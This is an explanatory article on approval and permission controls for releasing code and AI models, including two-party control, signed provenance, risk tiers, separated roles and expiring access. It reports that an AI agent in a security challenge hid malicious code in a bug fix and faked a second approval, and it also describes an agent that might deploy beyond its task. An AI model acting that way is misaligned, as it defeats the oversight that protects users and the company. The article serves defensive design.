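# Permission and approval controls on the release of code and AI models

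## What deployment permissions are and what they guard against

Deployment permissions are software-enforced rules about who may change a company's production systems, the live systems that serve users or hold sensitive data. Deploying means putting something new into production, such as a program, a setting or a set of model weights (the learned numbers that determine what an AI model does). A model that only employees can use still counts as deployed.

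A deployment permission determines whether an account may release a change. Companies often add an approval control as well. Under two-party control, also called multi-party authorization, a second authorized person must approve a change before it is released. A deployment gate blocks the change until it meets stated conditions, such as passing a test. Companies use these controls to try to prevent any one person or mistake from causing an unsafe release.

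Most of the machinery comes from ordinary software engineering, and it is easiest to see at work there first.

### One change to a program

Suppose an engineer at a company with a chatbot wants to raise the maximum length of a message. She edits a few lines of code on her own computer, which doesn't yet affect users. *Deploying Code* (Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues), a chapter of a 2020 book by Google engineers, divides the process of getting such a change into production into four steps: check in the code, build it, test it, and deploy it. The company can stop a bad change at any of these steps.

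She first submits her edit to version control, the shared record of the company's source code. The company can require a colleague to approve the edit before it is accepted. This code review is already a form of two-party control, since nobody can submit a change alone.

Next, the pipeline (the automated steps that build, test and deploy software) turns the source code into an artifact, a file or package that the company can deploy. It is safer to give only the pipeline permission to build for production. Spradlin and colleagues point out that if engineers could do this on their laptops, one of them might build from the wrong version or include unreviewed code, and an intruder on the laptop might replace the finished program with another.

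The pipeline then runs the tests, and a failed test blocks the release. Finally, someone requests the deployment. The company can limit who may make that request, and it can also set up production to reject any artifact without proof that it went through the earlier steps. Without that check, anyone who can reach production directly can skip the review, the official build and the tests.

Once live, the program runs under a service identity, an account that belongs to a program instead of a person. The program has the same access as that account, so restricting the account limits the damage a bad change can do. The company may also begin with a staged rollout, in which only a small share of users get the new version, and keep the old one ready for a rollback.

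### One model, from training run to live service

A model goes through a similar process. The training run ends by writing the weights to storage. Researchers test them, and someone enters the new version in a model registry, a catalogue of model versions with their records and approval status. Promotion moves the version to a more trusted stage, such as from testing to production. Before the rollout begins, engineers combine the weights with the code that serves them, settings such as content filters, and a system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message).

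A company can restrict who may write to the storage that holds finished weights, because tests give no assurance about a file that someone can overwrite afterwards. It can also restrict who may promote a version, deploy it, edit the system prompt, or widen the rollout from a few users to everyone. It can require one or two people to approve each of these actions.

*Frontier Model Security* (2023), a policy statement from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, described producing and deploying a model as almost identical to building and deploying software. That seems right for the sequence of steps, but less so for the review. A colleague can read twenty changed lines of code and object to one, but nobody can read a model's billions of learned numbers that way. Whoever approves a model therefore relies on test results. Those results apply only to the exact file that the testers used, so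 it is important to be able to tell one file from another.

### Digests, signatures and provenance

Engineers tell files apart with a digest, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents. Under SHA-256, a common method, the digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The full digest is always 64 characters long, even for an enormous file of weights. Changing a single weight alters the digest as thoroughly as capitalizing the "h" did.

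A digest identifies only a file's contents, so a company needs more than a digest to learn who made the file and from what. Spradlin and colleagues recount that when Google's engineers stored build records under the digest of each output, millions of records accumulated under the digest of the empty file, because so many different builds produced one.

A signer uses a secret key to compute a signature from a file's digest, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature matches the file. This proves only that someone with the secret key signed that digest. A thief who copies the key can also sign files, so companies try to keep signing keys where only the pipeline can use them.

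Provenance supplies the history. It is a signed record of the sources and steps from which someone made an artifact. For the chatbot program it might look like this, with invented values and shortened digests:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Artifact | chat-server, digest 2cf24dba… |
| Source | the company's chat-server code, version 9c41… |
| Dependencies | each library and the compiler, with a digest for each |
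| Builder | the company's build service |
| Command | build chat-server for production |
| Signature | made with the build service's key |

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of industry guidelines for protecting software between its source and its users, includes a standard record format with much the same fields. A deployment gate can use such a record to check that the signature was made with the build service's key, that the digest matches the file being deployed, and that the company allows the source. A record for model weights would list the training code, the data and the training run instead of source code and a compiler.

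### Four ways an unsafe release happens

Engineers make honest mistakes, such as building from a copy of the code that still contains an experiment, or enabling a test-only debugging feature in production. Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, in *Design for Least Privilege*, another chapter of the Google engineers' book, ask readers to consider how many of the commands they type by hand during an outage could make it worse with a single mistake.

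A malicious insider is someone with legitimate access who misuses it. They might hide a backdoor (a secret way into the system) in an innocent-looking change, or deploy an altered program that steals customers' passwords. At an AI company, they could replace a model's tested weights with a version they had trained further to stop refusing dangerous requests.

An outsider with a stolen account has the same powers as the account's owner until somebody notices. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, which describes the check the company runs on its own deployments, uses the term "insider risk" for both this case and dishonest employees.

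AI agents, which are models that act through software tools as well as answering questions, are a newer risk because they may do more than their task called for. For example, an engineer might ask an agent to fix a failing test and let it work through her own account. The agent might then deploy the fix to find out whether it works, because the account allows that. Barrett and colleagues at Google did not write about such agents in 2020, but they did list "rogue software taking unexpected actions against another system", alongside abusive operators and stolen credentials, as something that an audit should catch.

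Least privilege, the rule that each person or program gets only the access its task needs, applies to automated tasks as much as to people. For example, a script might update a settings file on a group of web servers. If the script logs in with broad administrative powers, a bug in it can take down every server at once, and anyone who steals its credentials controls them all. If the servers accept only a new settings file from the script, a bad file can still do harm, but the script can't shut the servers down permanently or read their data. The same reasoning applies whether the account belongs to a short script or a capable AI agent.

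Training for careless people, vetting for dishonest ones, stronger logins against thieves, and better-behaved models are all worth having, but each addresses only one cause. A limit on what one account can do alone applies in every case, and nobody has to identify the cause first. This matters because the software that receives a deployment request can check only the account and the file, and neither reveals a motive. Google says the limit in its own check holds whether the person means harm, has lost control of the account, or received the access by accident.

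How a second approver helps depends on who submits the change. If an engineer makes a typo, she may spot it. A malicious insider must either recruit her or write a change subtle enough to get past her, and he risks his job if she notices. An outsider who has taken over one account must take over another or write a similarly subtle change. An AI agent must wait for approval from someone who knows what the task was supposed to be.

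The protection depends on the separation between accounts. Spradlin and colleagues acknowledge that code review does not stop two insiders who collude, or an outsider who has captured several accounts. Barrett and colleagues add that employees at large companies tend to use the same kind of centrally managed workstation, so an attacker who can break into one may be able to break into the approver's as well. Motive does matter when a review rule isn't technically enforced, because a conscientious engineer will follow it anyway but a thief will ignore it. A company that wants the rule to work against both has to make it impossible to skip.

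### Three questions about any deployment

Discussions of these controls often treat three separate questions as one: whether the person is allowed to deploy, whether the artifact is the one the reviewers approved, and whether the artifact is safe.

Controlling who can deploy requires authentication, which establishes who is asking, and then authorization, which determines whether that person or program may do what it asks. Spradlin and colleagues argue that these checks are not enough, because someone with every right to deploy can pick the wrong file by mistake or a harmful one on purpose. In their view, production must also verify what is arriving. Digests, signatures and provenance exist for that purpose.

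None of this addresses the third, because even a flawless provenance record shows only where a model came from, not whether it is dangerous. The SLSA documentation states that its guidelines give no assurance that developers followed secure coding practices and do not cover organizations that deliberately produce malicious software.

A release can be authorized and match the approved version but still be unsafe. For example, an engineer might redeploy last year's version of a program after researchers have found a security hole in it. She has permission, and the digest matches the version her colleagues approved, but they approved it before anyone knew about the hole. A newly approved model can fail in the same way if, within hours of its release, users discover a behavior that the testers never thought to look for.

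Permissions settle only the first two questions, but they can force somebody to address the third. A company can set a gate to block a model until the test results are in and a named person has accepted them. The gate can check that the results exist and that the acceptance came from the right account. People have to judge whether the tests were any good and whether the named person read the results.

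### From missile crews to model weights

The idea of requiring two people for a dangerous act predates software pipelines. To launch a Minuteman nuclear missile, two officers must turn two keys at the same time, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. The American military's general rule is called the "two-person concept". The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) states that the rule is meant to keep anyone acting alone from carrying out an "incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" on a nuclear weapon, which covers both error and malice. The same instruction allowed personnel to break the rule when an emergency immediately threatened people's safety or the weapon's security, but not for a war exercise. Software companies have a similar exception called the emergency bypass, a logged way to deploy without the usual approval during an outage.

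The Air Force folded that instruction into a broader one, *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020). The two-person concept requires each person present to know the task well enough to notice if the other does it wrong. An engineer who approves a change without understanding it would not meet that standard.

Banks apply a similar rule to money, called dual control. In the textbook chapter *Banking and Bookkeeping*, the security engineer Ross Anderson explains that when a bank splits responsibility for its transactions, most frauds require two or more members of staff to collude. Banks supplement this control with audits. Anderson also warns that the control is often illusory on computers. The bank's software may enforce the rules on the screen, but someone with full access to the underlying files can bypass the checks by altering several records together. A deployment system has the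 same weakness if employees click "approve" on a web page but the servers accept files from anybody who can log in.

The commercial rule became a subject of computer security research in 1987. That April, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney presented a paper arguing that earlier work had favored confidentiality, the military's concern, over integrity, which businesses needed. Confidentiality means controlling who may read information, while integrity means preventing wrong or unauthorized changes to it. Clark and Wilson proposed a policy based on separation of duties (dividing a task so that nobody can complete all of it alone), transactions that alter data only in permitted ways, and an audit trail. Deployment permissions belong to this tradition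 because they govern who may change a system.

Anthropic extended the rule to AI in its statement of 25 July 2023, where it called for two-party control over all systems used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models, the most capable models of their time. It compared this to vaults that open only with two people's keys, and to the multi-person reviews common in manufacturing, food, medicine and finance. Under its design, nobody has standing access to the environments most critical to production. An employee who needs access asks a coworker for it, gives a business reason, and receives it for a limited time. Anthropic said large technology companies already worked this way and small AI laboratories could too. It offered no measurements of how well the practice prevents incidents, and it was still putting the controls in place internally.

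The statement was mainly about protecting models from theft and misuse, and the approval it described was for a person's access. To keep track of the artifacts, Anthropic looked to SLSA and to secure development practices from NIST, the American standards agency, which together would let a company trace a deployed model back to its developer. Barrett and colleagues had observed three years earlier that an approver can be much more confident about a specific action than about a broad grant of access. A coworker who approves the deployment of one digest knows which file will go live, but approving an hour of access to production means agreeing to whatever the account holder deploys in that hour.

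## Listing and ranking the changes that need approval

A company can require approval only for changes it knows about, so it first needs a list of everything that can alter a live model's behavior. If a chatbot refuses a request on Monday and answers it on Tuesday, someone may have reworded the system prompt, relaxed a filter, or sent the traffic to a different model, without changing any model's weights.

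| What can change | A change that could alter the chatbot's answers |
|---|---|
| Model weights | A newly trained version replaces last month's |
| Serving code | A bug drops the first half of each conversation |
| System prompt | A new instruction tells the model to avoid a topic |
| Safety filters and their thresholds | A filter that blocked messages at a risk score of 0.7 now blocks them at 0.9 |
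| Routing settings | Long questions go to a cheaper model |
| Tool access | The model gains the ability to send email |
| Training code | An edit alters how the program adjusts the weights |
| Reward signals | Human raters get new instructions about which answers to prefer |
| Training data | An engineer adds a large batch of forum posts |
| Outside libraries | A new release of a text-processing library splits words differently |

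Changes to training code, reward signals and training data reach users only when a model trained with them goes live. Most other changes can take effect within minutes. Changes to outside libraries can do either, because both the training programs and the live service depend on those libraries.

To find missing entries, engineers can take one of the chatbot's answers and trace everything that shaped it. For each item, they should record where the company stores it, which accounts can edit it, and what check an edit must pass before it reaches users. They should mark the item as a gap if nobody can name a check.

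### Changes made as data or settings

A gate on code misses many of these changes, often because engineers deliberately moved them out of the code so that people could make them faster. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway through which PayPal's developers and applications reach more than 100 AI models. Early versions hard-coded the choice of vendor, so every new model required a deployment. PayPal then moved its models, routes and prices into a registry that administrators can edit. A new model can now go from staging to general use without a deployment, so a rule requiring a second approver for every deployment would not apply to it.

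PayPal gave the registry its own controls. The program that loads it checks that every entry refers to something that exists, and does not start if the configuration is invalid. These checks can catch a negative price or a missing credential, but not a model that gives worse advice than the one it replaced. The system also has approval workflows, and new spending limits first run in shadow mode, where the gateway logs what a limit would have blocked without blocking it.

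Changes to settings also cause a large share of ordinary outages. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) cites industry reports that rank configuration and deployment changes as the largest category of outage triggers across cloud providers. Meta's six-hour global outage in October 2021 began with a routine configuration change to its network. Inside the company, however, Meta (2025) reported that code changes cause more production incidents than anything else, with configuration changes as "another large category". Meta now puts both kinds of change through the same mandatory health check during rollout.

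Health checks of this sort watch for crashes, errors and overloaded machines, but a model can start giving harmful answers without causing any of these. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, point out that a model's performance can decline while processor and memory use stay normal, and that its behavior depends heavily on data, which a code review does not cover. They reviewed 44 studies and found many proposed remedies, including gates that block models lacking the required evidence, but few had been evaluated in realistic production settings.

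### Grok's three failures in 2025

Between February and July 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI had three public failures with Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. According to xAI, none of them came from new model weights.

In February, users reading Grok's system prompt found an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". The company reverted it once users complained. Babuschkin said that Musk was not involved and that "the system is working as it should", since anyone could read the prompt. The second claim seems generous, because the open prompt helped people find the change only after it went live, and one employee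 had still been able to release it alone.

In May, Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who got such an answer after asking about a baseball player's salary. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, then said that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14 had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI also said, in the statement reproduced by VentureBeat, that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented".

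xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. VentureBeat noted that xAI had neither named anyone nor explained how the change got past its approval process. If xAI's account is right, its production system accepted a prompt that no reviewer had approved.

The July failure, in which Grok posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler", had a different cause. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that an update to code upstream of the bot, on the night of July 7, had unexpectedly brought in "a set of deprecated instructions". The instructions affected how Grok interpreted users' posts and, xAI said, left it susceptible to posts with extremist views. The update was live for 16 hours. In its statement,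 reposted on the site *groks instructies*, xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". It said it had removed the old code and restructured the system, and would publish the new prompt.

xAI's promise in May was about employees editing the prompt, but in July the instructions arrived with a code update. A company that lists "system prompt" in its inventory should therefore mean the complete text that reaches the model, after every program has added its part. The pipeline can assemble that text before a release and show a reviewer how it differs from the live version. In July, such a comparison would probably have shown the retired instructions coming back.

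### Mistakes and tampering in training

Training changes are harder to spot because the person who makes one may not see its effect for days or weeks. OpenAI's researchers had an early example while fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to write text that people would rate highly. They trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict the human ratings. The training program then adjusted GPT-2 to raise its predicted rating, minus a penalty for drifting too far from its original way of writing, which kept the text readable. In simplified form, the program maximized

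R = r − βK

where r is the predicted rating, K measures the drift from the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that a refactor, a reorganization of code that should not change its behavior, flipped the sign of the reward and also the sign of the penalty. Reversing the whole formula once would give −r + βK, which favors both low ratings and drift, so the model would normally end up writing gibberish. With the penalty's sign flipped as well, the program probably maximized −r − βK, and so looked for the worst-rated text that was still fluent English.

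The researchers had told their raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, but because of a misplaced minus sign in the code, GPT-2 soon wrote nothing else, even when given an innocent opening. The researchers were asleep and found out only when the run had finished. They suggested a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker halt the production line, so that any rater could have stopped the training. A second reader of the code might also have caught the error, but a misplaced minus sign is easy to miss. A short trial run, with someone reading the output before the full run began, would have been a more dependable check.

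Bad data can have a similar effect without any bug. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) fine-tuned reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single field, either medicine or finance, and studied how harmful examples could invert the models' preferences. Language models trained on the same pairs were affected far less. A thousand examples would be a small addition to most training collections, so if a company reviews its reward code but lets anyone add rating data, the review is easy to bypass.

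In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern whom it accused of tampering with the code of a model-training project. According to Chen, in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*, an internal notice said the intern had acted out of dissatisfaction with how the team shared its resources. The intern repeatedly denied any wrongdoing.

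Posts on Chinese social media claimed the tampering had disrupted more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. But Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern*, reports that ByteDance called this "seriously exaggerated" and said its commercial projects and large models were unaffected. ByteDance then sued for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology, and a Beijing court accepted the case. TechNode reports that legal experts thought the sum was in line with direct losses such as wasted computing power.

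ByteDance alleges that the tampering took place in June and July. If so, one intern could interfere with a shared training project over two months, and an approval check at deployment would not have helped, because the loss occurred during training. Training code needs its own limits on who can edit it, even when the resulting model will never reach users.

### Ranking by harm, reversibility and reach

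Requiring two approvals for everything on the list would soon wear people out. Engineers at Meta submit tens of thousands of code changes a day, according to *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026). KL and colleagues saw engineers stop investigating alarms from a health check once most of them were false. Approvers who get many trivial requests will probably stop examining them too.

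A company can rank changes by the worst harm they could plausibly do, how completely it could undo them, and how many people they would reach. Rolling back a change restores the earlier version but doesn't undo the effects the change has already had. xAI could delete the retired instructions, but people had already been reading Grok's posts for 16 hours. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as OpenAI did with an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025, but it can't recall weights that other people have downloaded.

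The ranking should start with the harm a change could do. A change that could do severe or permanent harm belongs in the high tier however few people it reaches, and a change that could do almost none belongs in the low tier. For everything in between, a change that reaches everyone at once belongs in the high tier, and one that starts small and is easy to undo belongs in the medium tier. Averaging the three ratings would be a mistake because it can hide a serious risk. If a company relaxes its filter on weapons instructions for only 1% of users, the small reach lowers the average, but one dangerous user among them may be enough to cause severe harm.

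| Change | Worst plausible result | Undoing it | Reach | Tier and approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model weights | Help with serious crimes | Rollback, if the company hosts the model | All users | High: two approvers, one from another team, after full tests |
| Looser filter on weapons instructions | Help with an attack | Impossible once someone has the answer | 1% of users | High: two approvers, one a specialist in that danger |
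| New tool that makes payments | Lost money | Often impossible | Users who turn it on | High: two approvers, one from security |
| Reworded system prompt | Offensive or biased answers | Minutes, but people keep screenshots | All users at once | High: two approvers, who read the complete text |
| Edited reward code | A ruined training run | Discard the run and pay for another | No users before the model's release | Medium: one approver, after a short trial run |
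| Updated outside library | Errors or garbled answers | Rollback in minutes | 1% of users at first | Medium: one approver, after automatic tests |
| More servers for an approved version | A higher bill | Minutes | All users | Low: automatic checks |
| Corrected spelling in a code comment | None | Minutes | Nobody | Low: automatic checks |

These placements are a starting point, and a company with different products would change some of them. The scheme rewards caution, since an engineer who first offers a harmless-looking prompt edit to only 1% of users needs one approver instead of two. Anything missing from the list should count as high until somebody has classified it, because otherwise people could avoid approval by inventing a new kind of setting.

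The person who writes a change should not choose its tier. *SENTRY* (2026), a paper on technology changes in financial institutions, reports that many major incidents began with changes rated low risk, and attributes this to the questionnaires in which staff rate their own work. Approvers provided only a weak check, since about four people looked at each request but the average review took ten minutes. Software can assign the tier based on the files and settings that a change touches, and let the change's author raise it but not lower it.

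The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its risk. The GPT-2 bug, for example, was an error in the signs in a formula. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a study at Amazon Prime Video, found that the number of lines added or deleted was a noisy predictor of risk, and that the structural complexity of the code was a much stronger one. Its best model caught 83% of the risky changes on average.

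### Gating only the riskiest code at Meta

Code changes are the hardest to rank by hand. *Learning from Change* (2026) cites an estimate that changes cause up to 70% of outages in live systems. But almost every individual change is harmless. At Meta, about two in a thousand cause an outage, according to Liu and colleagues.

Meta used to freeze its code during busy periods such as the holidays. It later asked experts to name the most sensitive parts of the code and gated changes to them. Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, checked the experts' choices against past outages. The experts' lists would have held back 27.3% of changes, including 38% of those that caused outages. A statistical model that held back the same number of changes would have caught 60.8%. The model relied mostly on whether the same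 code had caused outages before, how many reviewers the change had, and how many files it touched.

In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) then tried language models, which can read the code itself. The best one was trained on Meta's past code changes, then trained further on which of them caused severe incidents. The researchers tested it on about 181,000 changes from the summer and early fall of 2023, of which 305 had caused such incidents.

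| Riskiest changes held back | Incidents caught by holding changes at random | By the statistical model | By the best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

Holding back the riskiest tenth of changes would have stopped about 18,000 changes to catch 129 bad ones, or roughly 140 for each incident avoided. That is far better than chance and probably worth it during a holiday rush, but the other 176 bad changes would have gone through, leaving most of the incidents to other defenses.

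Meta used a statistical model in its winter 2023 freeze. Mockus and colleagues report that the model held back 16% of changes, and that about a third of those went ahead after the engineer gave a reason. Engineers released 42% more changes than the year before and outages fell by 52%, but much else at Meta may have changed between the two winters.

*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, which Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues at Meta published in July 2026, reports a newer experiment with a control group. The researchers took more than 15,000 code changes from the riskiest 5% and randomly chose which would get an additional reviewer. Code authors who tried to release one of those changes without approval from that reviewer or another recommended expert saw a warning, which they could dismiss by giving a reason. Compared with the control group, code authors abandoned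 13% more of the changes, and 9.6% more ended up with a risk score below the high-risk threshold. Handling time rose by less than half a percent.

This is good evidence that an extra reviewer changes what authors do, with little downside. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the researchers measured comments, revisions and the risk model's own score instead of incidents. Liu and colleagues tried to make such reviews more useful by highlighting the passages that most influenced the score. In past outages, the top two passages included the faulty lines 54% of the time, and reviewers had to read only about a quarter of the changed code.

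Meta also uses the score to let changes that look safe skip human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI tools had raised the number of changes per developer by about half in a year, and reviewers were falling behind. Meta's system, RADAR, approves a change only if it passes a set of fixed rules, has a low enough risk score, and passes a language model's review of the code. By default, only the safest 5% of human-written changes qualify, while the limit for routine AI-written changes with a clean record is the safest 50%.

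RADAR had reviewed 535,000 changes by May 2026 and released 331,000. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and engineers reversed them a third as often. Meta picked these changes for their low risk, so they should cause fewer incidents whether or not the automatic review adds anything. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was not randomized. The result suggests that Meta can identify a large group of safe changes, but it doesn't show that human review was useless for them, let alone for other changes.

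An AI company should be careful about using these scores for changes to a model's behavior. Meta trained them on severe incidents in its own services, whose causes look very different from a politically slanted prompt. The randomized trial left out configuration changes, and in August 2025 Meta described its risk models for those as being at an earlier stage. The scores also predict accidents rather than sabotage, so a saboteur who knew how they worked could get a low score by making a small, tidy edit in a file with no history of trouble.

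For these reasons, a risk score should be able to add scrutiny to a change but not move it out of the high tier. RADAR has a similar limit. It sends code covered by American financial-reporting law to a person, whatever its score. An AI company could treat its system prompts, safety filters and reward code the same way. Reward code may need this protection most, because RADAR's language model counts refactoring that leaves behavior unchanged as a sign of safety, and the change that ruined OpenAI's GPT-2 run was meant to be that kind of refactoring.

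## Deciding who may change, approve and deploy

A company can use the ranking of its changes to set how many people must approve each one, but it must also decide who may do each part of the work and which parts the same person may not combine. If new model weights need two approvers and any of 100 engineers can be one, three friends on the same team can keep approving one another's models without checking them.

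### Six roles in one release

For example, a researcher trains a new version of the chatbot's model, a colleague reads the training code, and a third person tests the finished weights. Someone with authority over releases reviews and accepts the test results, and the pipeline then starts the rollout. Another person set up the deployment gate and can change its settings.

| Role | What the person may do | What the person may not do |
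|---|---|---|
| Author | Write code, train models, propose new prompts or filters | Overwrite finished weights or test results |
| Reviewer | Read a proposed change and accept or reject it | Edit the change and then accept it |
| Evaluator | Test the finished version and record the results | Alter the weights or drop a required test |
| Release approver | Read the results and accept or refuse the release | Alter the weights or the results |
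| Operator | Start an approved rollout, pause it or roll it back | Deploy anything that lacks approval |
| Gate administrator | Set who holds each role and how many approvals each tier needs | Write, approve or deploy changes |

The operator is usually the pipeline, plus a few engineers on call. Those engineers should be able to pause or reverse a rollout without a second person's approval, because a harmful version would keep running while they waited for it. But they should only be able to return to versions that are still approved. Otherwise, one of them could restore an old version that has a security hole.

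Most conflicts between roles arise only when one person holds both roles on the same change. An engineer who writes a change can review a colleague's, but she must not review, evaluate or approve her own. The evaluator should not also approve the release, because someone who wants the launch to go ahead may stop testing once the results look good enough. An approver who can also deploy might approve and release a file that nobody else has seen.

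A gate administrator can edit the list of approvers, and so can temporarily add a friend to it. Because this conflict of interest is permanent, an administrator should hold none of the other roles, even for other people's changes.

If the pipeline serves as the operator, a small company needs only four people: an author, a colleague who both reviews the code and runs the tests, a release approver and an administrator. High-tier changes need a fifth person because they require two approvers. A company with only three engineers could ask an outside firm to hold the administrator's account.

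The gate also has to require approval from a second person, not just a second account. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge with live internet access. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the report, one agent proposed a change to an open-source project that hid malicious code inside a real bug fix, then used a second account to fake an approval. A company can guard against this by tying every account to a named employee and never counting a service identity as the second person.

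A company must also decide what happens when a check fails and the author of the change thinks the check is wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that flagged flaws in training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practice. Human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. A company could also require that someone other than the environment's owner make the decision to dismiss a flag and give a written reason.

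### Access that expires

Few people need to handle finished weights every day. An engineer who works on them for two hours a week doesn't need access for the other 166. If she has permanent access, a thief who steals her account can use it immediately. Temporary access gives the thief about a 1% chance of getting into the account while access is active. Otherwise the thief has to request access, which alerts somebody.

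To get temporary access, an engineer says which files she needs, for how long and why. She proves her identity with a hardware key, and a second person approves or refuses the request. When the time is up, the system withdraws the access automatically.

The approver can check the stated reason if it is specific enough. A colleague can probably tell whether "copying version 14 to the test machines for Thursday's evaluation" is true, but "debugging" could cover almost anything. An auditor can also compare the reason with what the engineer then did.

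A hardware key is a small device that an employee plugs in or taps when logging in. It responds only to the genuine site, so a fake login page can't collect anything useful from it, as it can when people type in passwords or texted codes. The key doesn't help much if malware takes over the employee's laptop after login. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed further limits on stolen logins. Its most powerful cloud accounts require a new login every hour, and its systems reject sensitive operations from outside approved network locations.

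Exemptions from safety checks should expire too. ai.rud.is recounts that from May 2025 to April 2026, the vendors who supply Anthropic with human feedback used its models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. About 50,000 people, vetted only by the vendors, had about 133 million exchanges with the models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. If the exemption had expired every month, someone would have had to renew it about ten times and might have noticed the problem.

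Programs are harder to handle this way, since an automated pipeline can't tap a security key. A company can instead give each program a narrow permission, such as reading one folder of approved weights, and use fewer such programs. In August 2026 Anthropic said it had cut the number of accounts, both human and automated, with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data.

### Owners for critical files and for the rules

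A second pair of eyes is worth more if it belongs to someone who knows the file. A company can assign each critical file to a team and have version control refuse any change that nobody on that team has approved. For the chatbot, the list might look like this:

| Files | Whose approval a change needs |
|---|---|
| Safety filters and their thresholds | The safeguards team |
| System prompt | The team that sets rules for the chatbot's behavior |
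| Reward code | A researcher who works on reward models |
| Deployment scripts | The infrastructure team |
| This list and the approval rules | A second gate administrator |

Controls on who may change, approve and deploy give little protection unless the power to edit those controls is also restricted. Suppose new model weights need two approvals, and one administrator can change that number alone. An intruder in the administrator's account could set it to zero, release a bad model, and set it back to two. The release would look proper in the gate's records because it met the rule in force at the time.

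A change to the rules should therefore need approval under the existing rules. A stricter rule can take effect immediately, but before a looser one does, the system can also notify people outside the administrators' team and wait a day so that someone has time to object.

Whoever holds the master account for the whole system can still override the rule about who may change the rules. The company can lock away that account's credentials so that retrieving them takes two people, and alert the security team whenever anyone uses them.

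Written policies, like software settings, can be loosened by whoever is allowed to change them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, lets the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes. The board must approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. Anthropic also promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, with a record of what changed.

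### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

Both companies have described access controls like these, mainly as protection against theft. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) covers the supercomputers that the company was using to train its models in June 2024. OpenAI had built a service called AccessManager, which sent each access request to the approvers named in a policy for the requested resource. Access to storage that held model weights required more than one approver and expired unless the employee renewed it.

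AccessManager also used GPT-4 to steer people away from overly broad permissions. When an employee searched for a resource, the model suggested specific roles that gave access to it. The employee still had to request the role, and where the policy required it, several people had to approve the request, which gave them a chance to catch a bad suggestion.

OpenAI limited who could create or start the pipelines for its research infrastructure, and several people had to approve code before it was merged into the version OpenAI deployed from. It allowed exceptions when research needed them, with other safeguards to compensate. These controls applied to research machines, so they are weak evidence of how OpenAI approved a new version of ChatGPT.

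Anthropic called for two-party control in 2023, and its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company applied it to model weights. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is Anthropic's set of stronger protections for models that might help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of mass casualties. As in the 2023 design, an employee must give a reason for access and get a second person's approval, and the access expires. The employee must also log in with a physical security key.

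Anthropic also tightened the rules for changing code in repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure. It required extra reviews for some changes and assigned critical files to specific teams. Every commit (a saved set of edits) needed a cryptographic signature, which makes it harder to pass off an edit as a colleague's. Claude helped review routine changes. Anthropic required outside companies that host its models to have equivalent controls, including approval for model deployments.

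In February 2026 Anthropic said that a second employee had to approve access to weights "and other sensitive resources", but it redacted a footnote to that sentence. The August report still listed two-party approval among its ten controls. As ai.rud.is notes, Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Anthropic has good reason to hide weaknesses from attackers, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to tell whether the second approval covers every way of accessing the weights.

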